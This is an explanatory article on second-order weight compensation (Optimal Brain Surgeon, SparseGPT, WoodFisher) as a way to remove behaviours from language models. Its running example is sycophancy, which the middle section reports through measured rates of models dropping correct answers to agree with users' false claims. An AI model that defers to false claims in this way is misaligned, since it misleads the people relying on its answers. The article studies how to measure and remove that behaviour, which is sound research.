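# Second-order weight compensation as a way to remove behaviours from neural networks

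## What does it mean to remove a behaviour by changing weights?

Second-order weight compensation deletes parts of a trained neural network and adjusts what remains so that the network's output changes as little as possible. Hassibi and Stork introduced it as Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) to make networks smaller. The same calculation could in principle remove one unwanted behaviour, or one body of knowledge, from a large language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Few studies have tested that use directly, and most of the relevant evidence comes from work on deletion without compensation, on making models forget, and on other uses of the same mathematics.

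### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network consists of simple processing units, or neurons, arranged in successive layers. The strength of each connection between two neurons is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, as explained in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x, its input activations, by a matrix W to produce a new list y, where yᵢ is the sum over j of Wᵢⱼxⱼ. The weight Wᵢⱼ determines how strongly input j affects output i, and deleting that weight means setting it to zero. Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's openly released model, has about eight billion weights. Every prompt passes through the same matrices, so deleting weights to change how the model responds to one kind of prompt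 can also change how it responds to any other.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a fragment of one), averaged over many examples. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The loss depends on every weight, and its gradient is a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each weight changes slightly. Training uses these slopes to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, until the slopes are close to zero.

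At a minimum, the slope of the loss is almost zero, so the effect of deleting a weight has to be estimated from the curvature. Suppose training has left a weight at w₀. Moving it to w raises the loss by roughly ½h(w − w₀)², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Deleting the weight sets w to 0, which raises the loss by about ½hw₀². Deleting a weight of 1 with h = 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.05, while deleting a weight of 0.2 with h = 10 raises it by about 0.2, four times as much even though the weight is five times smaller.

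With n weights, the second derivatives of the loss form an n-by-n table, the Hessian H. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight, and its off-diagonal entries show how changing one weight alters the slope along another. If g is the gradient and δw lists the changes to all the weights, the loss changes by approximately gᵀδw + ½δwᵀHδw. The first term is zero at a minimum of the loss. The Hessian is hard to use because of its size. A network of about 2,600 weights already has a Hessian of some 6.5 million entries, and eight billion weights would need about 6 × 10¹⁹.

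### Pruning and its two decisions

Pruning is the deletion of weights from a trained network. People now do it mainly to make models smaller and faster, but Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), also wanted networks that needed fewer training examples and did better on new data, since a network with too many weights for its data tends to fit the noise. For each of the 2,578 adjustable parameters in a network that recognised handwritten digits, they computed a saliency, the predicted rise in loss if that parameter were deleted, using the ½hw² from the valley picture. They then deleted the parameters with the lowest saliency and retrained the network. They could delete up to 1,500 parameters, about 60%, with almost no change in training or test error. Deleting the smallest parameters first did clearly more harm, and deleting parameters at random did far more harm than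 either.

Anyone pruning a network has to choose which weights to delete and what to do with the rest. One can leave the remaining weights unchanged or retrain them, as Le Cun and colleagues did. OBS instead calculates their new values from the inverse of the Hessian.

A toy case shows why the remaining weights matter when one is deleted. Two weights receive the same input, and the network works perfectly when they add up to 2, so the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Both start at 1. Deleting the first weight raises the loss to 0.5 if the second stays at 1, but changing the second to 2 brings the loss back to zero. Calculating this adjustment, called compensation, requires the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which Le Cun and colleagues ignored to keep the calculation manageable. Hassibi and Stork reported large off-diagonal entries in every problem they had investigated.

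Someone removing a behaviour wants the network's output to change a great deal on some prompts and hardly at all on the rest, and has to supply examples of both kinds of prompt. Compression, by contrast, aims only to preserve whatever the network does.

### A model that agrees with false claims

Suppose a model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question, but picks B when the user adds "I think it's B". Researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define the factual kind as a model's movement towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief, relative to the answer it would otherwise give. That comparison is essential because a model that agrees with a false claim about an unfamiliar fact may do so from ignorance rather than deference. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore restricts its examples to facts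 that a model judges correctly. A deletion built on examples of ignorance would target the wrong behaviour.

The target set contains examples of the behaviour to be removed. It is called the forget set in the literature on unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the effect of certain data or knowledge). Shapira and colleagues built theirs from questions that the model answered correctly on its own. They added a user who either backed a wrong option or merely doubted the right one, and kept only the cases in which the model abandoned its correct answer, 512 for each model. The retain set contains examples of behaviour that should stay the same, which in this study were the neutral factual questions and general instructions. A retain set should also include agreement with true claims, as found in the data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. That paper pairs each false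 claim with a true one, keeping the user's pressure and the assistant's reply identical so that only the truth of the claim differs.

No retain set is complete. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facts to be forgotten make a finite list, while "everything else" the model knows cannot be written down. Collateral damage is any unwanted change outside the target, including changes that no retain example would reveal.

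Removing sycophancy is most likely to damage a model's willingness to accept good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to a suggested answer, on questions where the suggestion was right half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from an apparently trustworthy source, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus was less sycophantic but also harder to correct. This might reflect entanglement, in which the target behaviour and something worth keeping depend on the same weights or directions. Behavioural figures alone cannot show whether it does, so Shapira and colleagues also deleted weights, though without compensating for the loss.

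### The rival routes

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as retraining a model from scratch, with the same learning algorithm, on the training data minus the forget set (the data to be unlearned). This is the reference standard for removing knowledge, but it requires a full training run. It is less suited to removing sycophancy, because many researchers attribute that behaviour to training on human approval rather than to a set of documents that could be removed.

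Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) reports that most unlearning of language models is done this way, often through gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) instead of lowering it.

Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to particular inputs. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) gives the example of editing the model's answer to which fictional universe Superman belongs to. The model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, but its answer to a question about baseball records should not change. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the usual measures as reliability (the edited question), generalizability (its rewordings) and locality (unrelated questions).

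Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) took the average activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct when it was about to disagree with a user and subtracted the average when it was about to agree. Buchan then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer during generation.

### When would a removal count as surgical?

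People who work on these methods like to call them "surgical". For that claim to be testable, it has to mean at least that the target behaviour decreases on examples nobody used to choose the weight change, that all other behaviour stays within a stated tolerance, and that the change lasts.

Unlearning methods can fail badly on unseen examples. Peleg and colleagues took a small Llama model and applied several unlearning methods to 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One method, RMU, redirects a layer's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. When RMU was trained on data from an earlier benchmark, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions, which did not name the shuttle, raised the figure to 80%, and with reversed questions, which went from the fact to the event, it was 100%. Better training data fixed this for most of the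 other methods but not for RMU. For the running case, the equivalent test uses new questions, new wordings and other kinds of pressure, such as a user who objects after the model has answered.

The tolerance must be a number fixed in advance, and the retain examples used to check it must also be new. Peleg and colleagues show why with GradDiff, a form of fine-tuning that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. GradDiff removed every direct answer about Challenger. On the earlier benchmark, which tested retention with the same questions used in training, the model's retention score rose from 27.7% to 44.9%. But on new questions, general knowledge accuracy fell from 86% to 64%, and accuracy on questions that shared only the form of the forgotten ones fell from 36% to 6%.

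Whether a test detects side effects also depends on which behaviours it measures. Buchan found that steering against sycophancy cut agreement with factually correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Agreement with the corresponding false statements was below 6% before steering, so a test that used only those would have recorded no harm. This result comes from one method on one model, but unexpected side effects are common in steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours on three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed others, and that similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the coupling. Checking only the behaviours that seem related to the target is therefore a poor way to look for side effects.

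Scoring answers as right or wrong can also hide damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues that side effects are a matter of degree, and that checks against fixed answers can make a large edit seem to have almost none. If the probability of a correct answer drops from 95% to 55%, it may still be the model's first choice, and such a check will miss the drop. A sensible tolerance would cover shifts in probability as well as accuracy. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size, as Shapira and colleagues did, would also help show how much disturbance deletion itself causes.

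Existing methods have the most trouble with the test of durability. Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten invented authors and then fine-tuned it on harmless material. Training on questions about the names of *other* authors, phrased in the same way as the forgotten ones, brought the forgotten names back. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates were enough, whereas training on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered nothing. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that forgotten content can also return without fine-tuning. Storing weights at 4-bit precision, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run, restored it in models that had passed their checks at 16 bits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), later fine-tuning also removed some edits, and it removed more when it changed only the edited layers.

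None of these durability results comes from compensated deletion, which might do better or worse. Le Cun and colleagues defined deletion as setting a parameter to zero and freezing it there, but anyone who fine-tunes an openly released model can unfreeze it. The remaining weights, which were adjusted to compensate, will also change in fine-tuning like any others. To test durability in the sycophancy example, one would fine-tune the altered model on harmless data, compress it, and repeat the test with unseen false claims. Some return of sycophancy would not by itself prove that the removal had failed, since a model that had never been sycophantic could presumably learn to be. The fair comparison is with how quickly such a model learns it. Unlearning researchers can use a model retrained without the forget set for this comparison, but there is no obvious equivalent for sycophancy.

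## How does Optimal Brain Surgeon adjust the surviving weights?

When Optimal Brain Surgeon sets a chosen weight to zero, it adjusts the surviving weights so that the loss rises as little as possible. This minimisation problem has an exact solution when the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so Hassibi and Stork began by replacing the true loss with a quadratic approximation.

### The quadratic approximation

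Let δ list the changes to all the weights. A Taylor expansion around the trained weights gives the change in loss as

ΔE = gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. OBS keeps only the middle term.

Dropping gᵀδ assumes that training has reached a minimum. People often stop training before that point, and *Early Brain Damage* (Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, 1996) showed that the saliencies in Le Cun and colleagues' Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) are wrong when they do. Dropping the higher-order terms assumes that the loss stays close to quadratic over the whole distance the weights move, and deleting a large weight moves it a long way. OBS also needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction. Otherwise ½δᵀHδ has no single lowest point and H may have no inverse. A later blog post, also titled *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, points out that the original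 derivation relies on this assumption without stating it.

OBD also ignores the off-diagonal entries of H, so its saliency for weight q is ½H_qq w_q², and the predicted rise in loss from deleting several weights is the sum of their saliencies. Using only the diagonal makes OBD fast, since computing it takes about as much work as computing the gradient. On Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the prediction matched the real rise in loss for up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the real loss climbed faster than predicted. They attributed this to the missing off-diagonal terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and the missing higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

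### Deriving the update

Deleting weight q fixes one entry of δ, because δ_q must equal −w_q. All the other entries are free. The task is therefore to minimise ½δᵀHδ subject to δ_q + w_q = 0, and the standard tool for a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the constraint:

L = ½δᵀHδ + λ(δ_q + w_q).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every entry of δ is zero. This gives Hδ + λe_q = 0, where e_q is a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives δ = −λH⁻¹e_q. Here H⁻¹e_q is simply column q of the inverse Hessian, and its qth entry is [H⁻¹]_qq. The constraint then forces λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, so

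δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q.

Putting this back into ½δᵀHδ gives the saliency of weight q:

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

Column q of the inverse Hessian sets the proportions in which the weights move, and the fraction in front scales the move so that weight q becomes zero. Under the quadratic approximation, Hδ is the slope of the loss after the change, and the intermediate equation Hδ = −λe_q means that this slope is zero in every position except q. The surviving weights therefore minimise the approximate loss with weight q held at zero. Retraining them would give the same values if the loss were exactly quadratic, but OBS computes them in one step.

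OBD uses H_qq, the curvature along weight q when all the other weights stay fixed. OBS uses 1/[H⁻¹]_qq, the curvature along weight q when the others move to limit the damage, and this is never larger than H_qq. The two are equal when H is diagonal, because column q of H⁻¹ then has a single non-zero entry and the surviving weights do not move. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which adapts OBS to language models, derives OBD and OBS as special cases of one formula. Hassibi and Stork note that pruning by size alone amounts to assuming equal curvature in every direction.

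### Two weights with correlated inputs

Consider a single linear unit, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1 and a squared-error loss. Suppose its Hessian is

H = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so that H⁻¹ ≈ [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]].

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second unchanged increases the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. The OBS update is −(1/2.78) × (2.78, −2.22) = (−1, 0.8). It raises the second weight from 1 to 1.8, which reduces the increase in loss to 1/(2 × 2.78) = 0.18.

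Compensation reduces the error because the surviving input partly predicts the deleted one. For a linear unit with this loss, each entry of the Hessian is an average of products of inputs, so the 0.8 is the average of x₁x₂ over the data. If both inputs average zero, it is also their correlation. The best linear guess at x₁ from x₂ is 0.8x₂, and adding 0.8 to the second weight puts that guess into the output in place of the missing input. The remaining error is x₁ − 0.8x₂, the part of the deleted input that the surviving one cannot predict. Its average square is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and half of that is the 0.18 increase in loss. *CORP* (2026), a method for pruning whole structures out of a network, proves that for a layer with many inputs, the error left after compensation is the removed weights multiplied by the part of the removed inputs that the surviving ones cannot predict.

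With uncorrelated inputs, the second weight would not move and the loss would still rise by 0.5. With a correlation of 0.99, the loss would rise by only about 0.01. With identical inputs, as in the earlier toy case where the two weights only had to add up to 2, the second weight can compensate fully and the loss does not rise. The formula can't be used in that case, though, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse.

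All these increases in error are averages over the data used to compute the Hessian, and compensation can make the error on individual inputs larger than plain deletion would. On the input (1, 1), which is typical of this data, the original unit gives 2, plain deletion gives 1 and compensated deletion gives 1.8. On the input (1, −1), which is unusual because the inputs are so strongly correlated, the original unit gives 0, plain deletion gives −1 and compensated deletion gives −1.8. Protecting a rare behaviour therefore requires enough examples of it in the data to affect the average.

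### Deleting several weights together

A weight's saliency is calculated on the assumption that all the other weights survive. In the example, each weight has a saliency of 0.18, but deleting both raises the loss by 1.8, five times the sum of their saliencies. After the first is deleted, the second has a value of 1.8 and supplies the whole output, so deleting it raises the loss by a further ½ × 1.8² = 1.62.

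Stahlberger and Riedmiller, in *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, gave the formula for a whole group. It comes from the same derivation, with one multiplier for each deleted weight. If Q is the set of weights to delete and w_Q lists their values, then

δ = −[H⁻¹]_:Q ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹ w_Q, at a cost of ½w_Qᵀ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹w_Q,

where [H⁻¹]_:Q means the columns of the inverse Hessian that belong to Q, and [H⁻¹]_QQ the block whose rows and columns both belong to Q. With one weight in Q, these are the formulas above. With both weights of the example in Q, the cost comes out at 1.8, as it should. *S³* (2026), a scheme for describing structured patterns of deletion, uses the same pair of formulas for blocks of weights.

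*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) instead splits the weights into a set S to keep and a set C to delete, then finds the best shift in S. Minimising over S directly gives δ_S = H_SS⁻¹H_SC w_C, which is again 0.8 in the example. This form shows that the update depends on H_SC, the block of the Hessian that links deleted weights to surviving ones, so if that block is zero, no adjustment of the survivors can help.

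The formula estimates how much deleting a given group of weights would increase the error, but it does not identify the group that would increase it least. A network of 58 weights has about 52 billion different groups of ten. Stahlberger and Riedmiller concluded that an exhaustive search was practical only for groups of up to three, so they considered only groups that contain all the outgoing connections of one neuron, which removes the neuron. They tried this on a network of 316 weights that sorted thyroid patients into three categories. Ordinary OBS took 511 minutes to cut the network to 28 weights. Deleting neurons first and single weights afterwards took 137 minutes and left 24 weights, with test accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 98.4% for the full network.

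Another shortcut is to rank every weight once, delete all the lowest-ranked ones in a single pass and then apply the compensating update. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes this version for networks whose neurons feed back into one another. It is fast, but the ranking leaves out how deleting one weight changes the loss added by deleting the next. In the two-weight example, the first deletion made that added loss nine times larger.

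### Computing the inverse Hessian

Hassibi and Stork deleted one weight at a time. They trained a fairly large network to a minimum, computed H⁻¹, and found the weight with the smallest saliency. If that saliency was much smaller than the current error, they deleted the weight and updated all the others. They then recomputed H⁻¹ for the changed network and repeated the process until no weight could be deleted without a large increase in error. The method needs an efficient way to compute H⁻¹ because it does so after every deletion.

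For a squared-error loss, the Hessian has two parts. One contains only first derivatives of the network's output. The other multiplies second derivatives by the remaining error, the gap between the correct answer and the network's answer. In a well-trained network that gap is small, and Hassibi and Stork set it to zero. For a network with one output, this leaves

H = (1/P) Σ XXᵀ,

a sum over P training examples in which X lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. Each example adds one term XXᵀ, and a standard matrix identity gives the new inverse from the old one:

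H⁻¹_(m+1) = H⁻¹_m − (H⁻¹_m XXᵀ H⁻¹_m) / (P + Xᵀ H⁻¹_m X),

where X comes from example m + 1. The recursion starts from H₀ = αI, a diagonal matrix with a small constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, in every diagonal position. After one pass through the data it yields the inverse of H + αI. The constant is what later work calls damping. It guarantees that an inverse exists, even for the two identical inputs above, and it also penalises large changes to the weights, for which the quadratic approximation is least reliable.

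In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a 1993 follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues extended the recursion to other losses, including cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used to train language models. They also acknowledged that the method takes a lot of computation. The work for each deletion grows with the number of examples times the square of the number of weights, which rules out the exact calculation for a model with billions of weights.

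Setting the remaining error to zero also makes compensation preserve what the network currently does, including its mistakes. Hassibi and Stork describe this step as replacing the correct answers with an imagined target that keeps the network near its present error. They saw preserving current behaviour as an advantage because it stopped pruning from refitting the noise in the training data. It is less desirable when the goal is to remove a mistake. If the data used to compute the Hessian included cases where a model gives in to a user's false claim, compensation would help preserve that behaviour.

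### Experiments on small networks

The first test of OBS used a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Hassibi and Stork trained it to zero error, then compared three ways to choose one weight to delete: taking the smallest weight, OBD and OBS. Each method chose a different weight. Only the OBS choice left a network that could still compute XOR, and the OBS update to the remaining weights brought the error back to zero without retraining. After either of the other deletions, no amount of retraining by gradient descent brought the error back to zero. When they repeated the test from other starting points, OBS chose the right weight every time, while the other two methods sometimes did.

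They then turned to the MONK's problems, which Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) had used to compare learning algorithms in *The MONK's Problems*. In each problem, a program must sort imaginary robots into two classes by a hidden rule. The robots have six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, which allow only 432 different robots. The networks they were trying to beat had already been trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small.

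| Problem | Rule for membership | Training examples | Weights before OBS | Weights after OBS | Reduction | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | Head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red | 124 | 58 | 14 | 76% | 100% |
| MONK-2 | Exactly two of the six attributes have their first value | 169 | 39 | 15 | 62% | 100% |
| MONK-3 | Green jacket and sword, or jacket not blue and body not octagonal | 122, of which 5% have the wrong label | 39 | 4 | 90% | 97.2% |

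The test set contains all 432 possible robots, so these accuracies cover every input the networks could receive. No test of a language model comes close to that coverage. But Hassibi and Stork compared overall scores, not individual answers. A score of 97.2% on MONK-3 means 12 errors. Exactly 12 robots have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, so a network that had learned only the second half of the rule would get the same score. Both the full and the pruned network may well have learned only that half, but two networks can also reach the same score with different mistakes.

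The MONK's results don't include a comparison with OBD or with uncompensated deletion, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from choosing the right weights and how much from adjusting the others. Hassibi and colleagues did compare OBS with OBD in 1993, on a 64-weight network that had to separate two overlapping categories of random data. They retrained the network for 60 rounds after each OBD deletion, but not after OBS deletions. Training error was about the same at first, then lower with OBS until it had removed 24 weights. After that, OBS did badly, possibly because the quadratic approximation had failed. On new data, OBS's error fell steadily and was lowest after 22 deletions, while OBD's tended to rise.

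In a second run, training stopped early, so the gradient was not zero, which violated one of OBS's assumptions. OBS still reduced the error on new data, which was lowest after 17 deletions. Another network used 65 weights to control a voltage in a photocopier. Pruning it to 34 weights with OBS left the error at 0.012, about where it had started, compared with 0.023 with OBD.

These comparisons favour OBS, but OBS both chose different weights to delete than OBD did and replaced retraining with a calculated update. None of the experiments isolated the effect of compensation, which would require deleting the weights OBS chose without adjusting the rest. Hassibi and colleagues thought that the results of pruning tests usually reflect the problems chosen more than the methods, but they made an exception for OBS and OBD on the grounds that the two minimise the same error and differ only in their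 approximations.

In the same paper, the group tried to save computation by keeping only the five directions of the inverse Hessian in which the loss is flattest. On the three MONK's problems, this version stopped at 28, 27 and 11 weights, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full calculation. (The 16 is one more than the 1992 paper reported for MONK-2.) Much of the advantage of OBS seems to depend on off-diagonal terms that such an approximation leaves out.

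Results on larger networks were less consistent. Hassibi and Stork pruned a network for NETtalk, a task of turning written English into speech sounds, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. They retrained it partway through, so the improvement can't be attributed to the update alone. *Pruning of a Large Network by Optimal Brain Damage and Surgeon* (1995) instead found OBD preferable on a network for detecting protein-coding regions in DNA, because it removed more weights with less computation.

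All this evidence tests compensation directly, but only for compression. Each network had a single task, so a deletion could not damage a second ability, and nobody was trying to make a network worse at one task while keeping it good at another. Even for a single task, the loss can be a poor guide to behaviour. When Le Cun and colleagues cut an entire layer from a digit-reading network with 10,000 parameters, its squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new digits, yet it classified more of the new digits correctly.

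## How is the calculation done for models with billions of weights?

Nobody can run Optimal Brain Surgeon on a language model as Hassibi and Stork described it, because the Hessian is too big. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with (7 × 10⁹)² = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill about 200 million terabytes, while the weights themselves fit in 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Inverting the Hessian by standard methods would take around 3 × 10²⁹ operations, since the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. Even for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16.8 million weights, the Hessian would take up 1,100 terabytes.

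Methods for large models therefore discard most of the Hessian. Some replace the model's loss with the error in one layer's output, which has a far smaller Hessian. Others keep the model's loss and approximate its curvature. In both cases, the discarded information limits which weights can compensate for which. Most of the evidence below comes from work on compensated deletion, but all of it is about compressing models rather than removing behaviours.

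### Preserving the output of one layer

Dong, Chen and Pan (2017) introduced an early layer-wise method in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*. They run a set of examples, now usually called calibration data, through the original network and record the inputs to each layer. They then delete some of each layer's weights and adjust the rest so that the layer's output on those inputs changes as little as possible.

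Let X hold the recorded inputs, with one column per example (or per token, in a language model). The layer computes WX. Changing one row of W by δ changes the corresponding row of the output by δX, and the squared error is

‖δX‖² = δXXᵀδᵀ = ½δ(2XXᵀ)δᵀ.

The Hessian for that row is therefore H = 2XXᵀ. It depends only on the inputs, so every row of W has the same H. In the full Hessian, the entries linking different rows are zero, because a weight affects only its own row of the output. The 4,096-by-4,096 matrix therefore needs only one H of the same size, which takes up 67 megabytes instead of 1.1 petabytes. Behera, Singh and colleagues (2026) calculated in *SARATHI* that one such H for each of the 32 layers of OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, takes up about 2.1 gigabytes in total.

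Using layer error as the goal also removes two of the assumptions behind OBS. The layer error is zero at the original weights, so the gradient is zero too, and the error is exactly quadratic, so there are no higher-order terms to drop. The OBS formulas are therefore exact for the layer's output, as *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) points out. However, the layer's output matters only through its effect on the rest of the model.

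Dong and colleagues proved a limit on that effect for a common type of feed-forward network. The error in the final output is at most the sum of the layer errors, each multiplied by the sizes of all the later weight matrices. The product of those sizes can be very large in a deep network, but they argue that the relative error stays manageable because the same product also scales up the output. Like the OBS saliency, the limit applies only to an average over the data.

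In tests, the layer-wise method did much better than deleting the smallest weights. Before any retraining, using it to remove 93% of the weights of a small digit-reading network raised the error from 1.76% to 3.10%, while deleting the smallest 92% raised it to 81%. Retraining brought both networks back below 2%, but took 510 steps after the layer-wise method and 140,000 after deletion by size.

Dong and colleagues calculated the inverse Hessian once per layer and used it for every deletion. Frantar and colleagues instead update it after each deletion. When weight p goes, its row and column drop out of H, and a single step of Gaussian elimination gives the new inverse:

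H⁻¹ − H⁻¹_:p H⁻¹_p: / [H⁻¹]_pp, without row p and column p.

Updating the inverse Hessian after deleting a weight takes about d² operations for a row of d weights, while inverting from scratch takes about d³. The method processes each row separately, records how much error each deletion adds, and then compares the rows to decide how many weights to remove from each.

They compared the two procedures on BERT, a language model from Google, using a question-answering test on which the full model scored 88.5. When they deleted enough weights to halve the computation, the model scored 87.8 with the repeated updates and 77.7 with the single calculation. When they cut the computation to a third, it scored 85.9 with the repeated updates and 3.6 with the single calculation. A ranking made only once doesn't account for the interaction between deletions shown in the earlier two-weight example.

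### How SparseGPT works

Updating the inverse after every deletion is too slow for a model with billions of weights. Each row loses different weights, so each row needs its own series of inverses, and the work for a d-by-d matrix grows as d⁴. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reduced this to d³ by making all the rows share one series. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this reduces the work by a factor of roughly 4,000.

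1. Run 128 passages of ordinary web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and compute H from the matrix's inputs. Add 1% of the average diagonal entry to the diagonal as damping.
2. Go through the columns of W in a fixed order, from left to right. When a row loses its weight in column j, adjust only that row's weights in later columns. Every row then needs the same inverse at column j, namely the inverse of the part of H that covers column j and everything after it.
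3. Obtain all these inverses at once from a Cholesky factorisation, which writes H⁻¹ as RᵀR, where R has only zeros below its diagonal. To delete a weight w in column j, subtract w/R_jj times row j of R from that row of W.
4. Choose the weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns. Give each weight in the block the score w²/R_jj² and, to remove half the weights, mark the half with the lowest scores. Carry out the deletions and updates for that block before scoring the next one, because the updates will have changed its weights.

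The fixed order makes compensation weaker. In the earlier example, two weights of 1 had inputs with a correlation of 0.8. The rows of R are then (1.67, −1.33) and (0, 1). Deleting the first weight subtracts (1, −0.8), which raises the second weight to 1.8, exactly as in ordinary OBS. Deleting the second weight subtracts only (0, 1), so the first weight stays at 1 and the error rises by 0.5 instead of 0.18. The scores reflect this difference, at 0.36 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Frantar and Alistarh found that, on a model with 2.7 billion weights, the layer errors were on average about 20% higher than with the best possible adjustment for the same deletions.

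Choosing which weights to remove one column at a time forces every column to lose the same share of its weights, even if some inputs matter far more than others. Choosing for the whole matrix at once means that the scores do not reflect the updates to the remaining weights. Both did significantly worse than choosing in blocks of intermediate size.

In SparseGPT's best-known result, from 2023, the method removed half the weights of OPT-175B in about four hours on one graphics processor. On text from Wikipedia, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better) fell from 8.35 to 8.21, whereas deleting the smallest half of each layer's weights raised it to about 43,000. On two other collections of text, perplexity rose slightly after SparseGPT, from 12.01 to 12.37 and from 10.13 to 10.36. Perplexity rose more in smaller models. For the smallest, with 125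 million weights, it went from 27.7 to 36.9 on the Wikipedia text.

A comparison on OPT-1.3B nearly isolates the effect of compensation. Deleting the smallest half of the weights raised perplexity from 14.6 to about 17,000. AdaPrune, an older method, also deletes the smallest weights but then adjusts the remaining ones by gradient descent to match the layer's original output. Perplexity was 32.5 with AdaPrune and 17.5 with SparseGPT. Most of the recovery therefore comes from adjusting the remaining weights, and the rest comes from SparseGPT's better choice of which weights to delete and its more accurate adjustment.

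Average scores can hide changes in particular abilities. When Frantar and Alistarh removed two of every four consecutive weights from OPT-175B, a stricter pattern that suits some hardware, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 70.3% to 69.1%. But accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 75.6% to 80.9%, and accuracy on hard science questions fell from 43.9% to 39.3%. They attribute such swings to noise in the tests, and they may be right. Anyone who needs the rest of the model to stay the same would still have to explain a five-point change in either direction.

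### Keeping the loss of the whole model

The layer-wise error counts all changes to a layer's output equally, whether or not the rest of the model makes any use of that output. Taking this into account requires gradients of the model's own loss. The usual tool is the Fisher information matrix,

F = the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one prediction, with the "correct" token drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities. For standard language models, this equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Pruning methods mostly use a cheaper version called the empirical Fisher, which uses the token that actually comes next in the text.

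Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, note that the true Fisher approaches the Hessian as the training loss approaches zero, while the empirical Fisher is not guaranteed to. When they compared the empirical Fisher with the exact Hessian on small image classifiers, the two had a similar pattern of entries but a different overall scale. Apart from the role of damping, an error in scale does not affect compensation, because the OBS update is a ratio of entries in the inverse, so the scale cancels. It does affect the predicted rise in loss. If the error also varied from layer to layer, the method would delete too much from some layers and too little from others.

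The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so WoodFisher divides the weights of large models into groups and keeps only the entries that link weights in the same group, which form square blocks along the diagonal. It computes the inverse with the same recursion that Hassibi and Stork used, usually with 100 to 400 gradients. Singh and Alistarh compared the predicted loss with the real loss while pruning half of a layer in a small image classifier, and the prediction was accurate for all three layers they tried. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) adapted the approach to BERT and extended it to remove small groups of connected weights together. According to Frantar and colleagues, methods of this kind need gradual pruning and a lot of retraining to recover good accuracy.

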